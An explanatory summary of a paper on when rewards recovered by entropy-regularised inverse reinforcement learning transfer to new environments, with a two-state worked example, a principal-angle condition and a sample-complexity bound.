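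In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study what a reward inferred from limited data can guarantee in a new environment. They start from a reward under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal. For entropy regularisation, they show that the demonstrator's shortfall from optimality equals λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and the one the reward predicts, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. When the observer infers a gap of 8.5 instead of 1, this shortfall is only about 0.0003, so the inferred reward easily meets the near-optimality condition.

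Watching behaviour in a second environment doesn't necessarily help. One example has two states, "good" and "bad", two actions and two demonstrators, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Both demonstrators earn 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in the bad state raises the probability of remaining there by a small amount β.

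For any β above zero, the two environments satisfy the rank condition, so an observer who knows both policies exactly can identify the reward up to a constant. But if β is small, both demonstrators act almost at random. The opposite reward, −1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, fits the first demonstrator perfectly and the second almost perfectly. If β = 0.01, the second demonstrator takes the action that favours the bad state 49.8% of the time, and under the opposite reward it would do so 50.2% of the time. Telling these rates apart would take roughly 49,000 decisions in that state.

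A third environment exposes the mistake. The good state is now permanent, and an agent in the bad state can choose whether to stay. With the true reward, a soft-optimal agent leaves the bad state with probability 79% at each step, but with the opposite reward, the figure is 4%. Averaged over the two starting states, using the wrong reward costs 4.81 in total reward and entropy bonus, out of about 16.2. (The published description of the third environment makes a different state depend on the action, but this version reproduces the published loss.)

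Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different the environments are. In each environment, potential shaping produces a set of reward changes that don't alter behaviour. The principal angles between two such sets measure how closely a change from one can resemble a change from the other. If the angles are large enough, a reward that makes both demonstrators nearly optimal also works well under any other transitions. With one demonstrator, they can guarantee this only for small changes in the transitions.

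They also give an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a reward under which all K demonstrators are within ε of optimal, in a number of steps proportional to K²/ε². Halving ε quadruples the number of steps. When the environments are similar, the shortfall has to be very small before we can infer much from it about a new one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same standard for entropy-regularised problems with a fixed number of steps, scoring an inferred reward by its worst loss over a set of environments.
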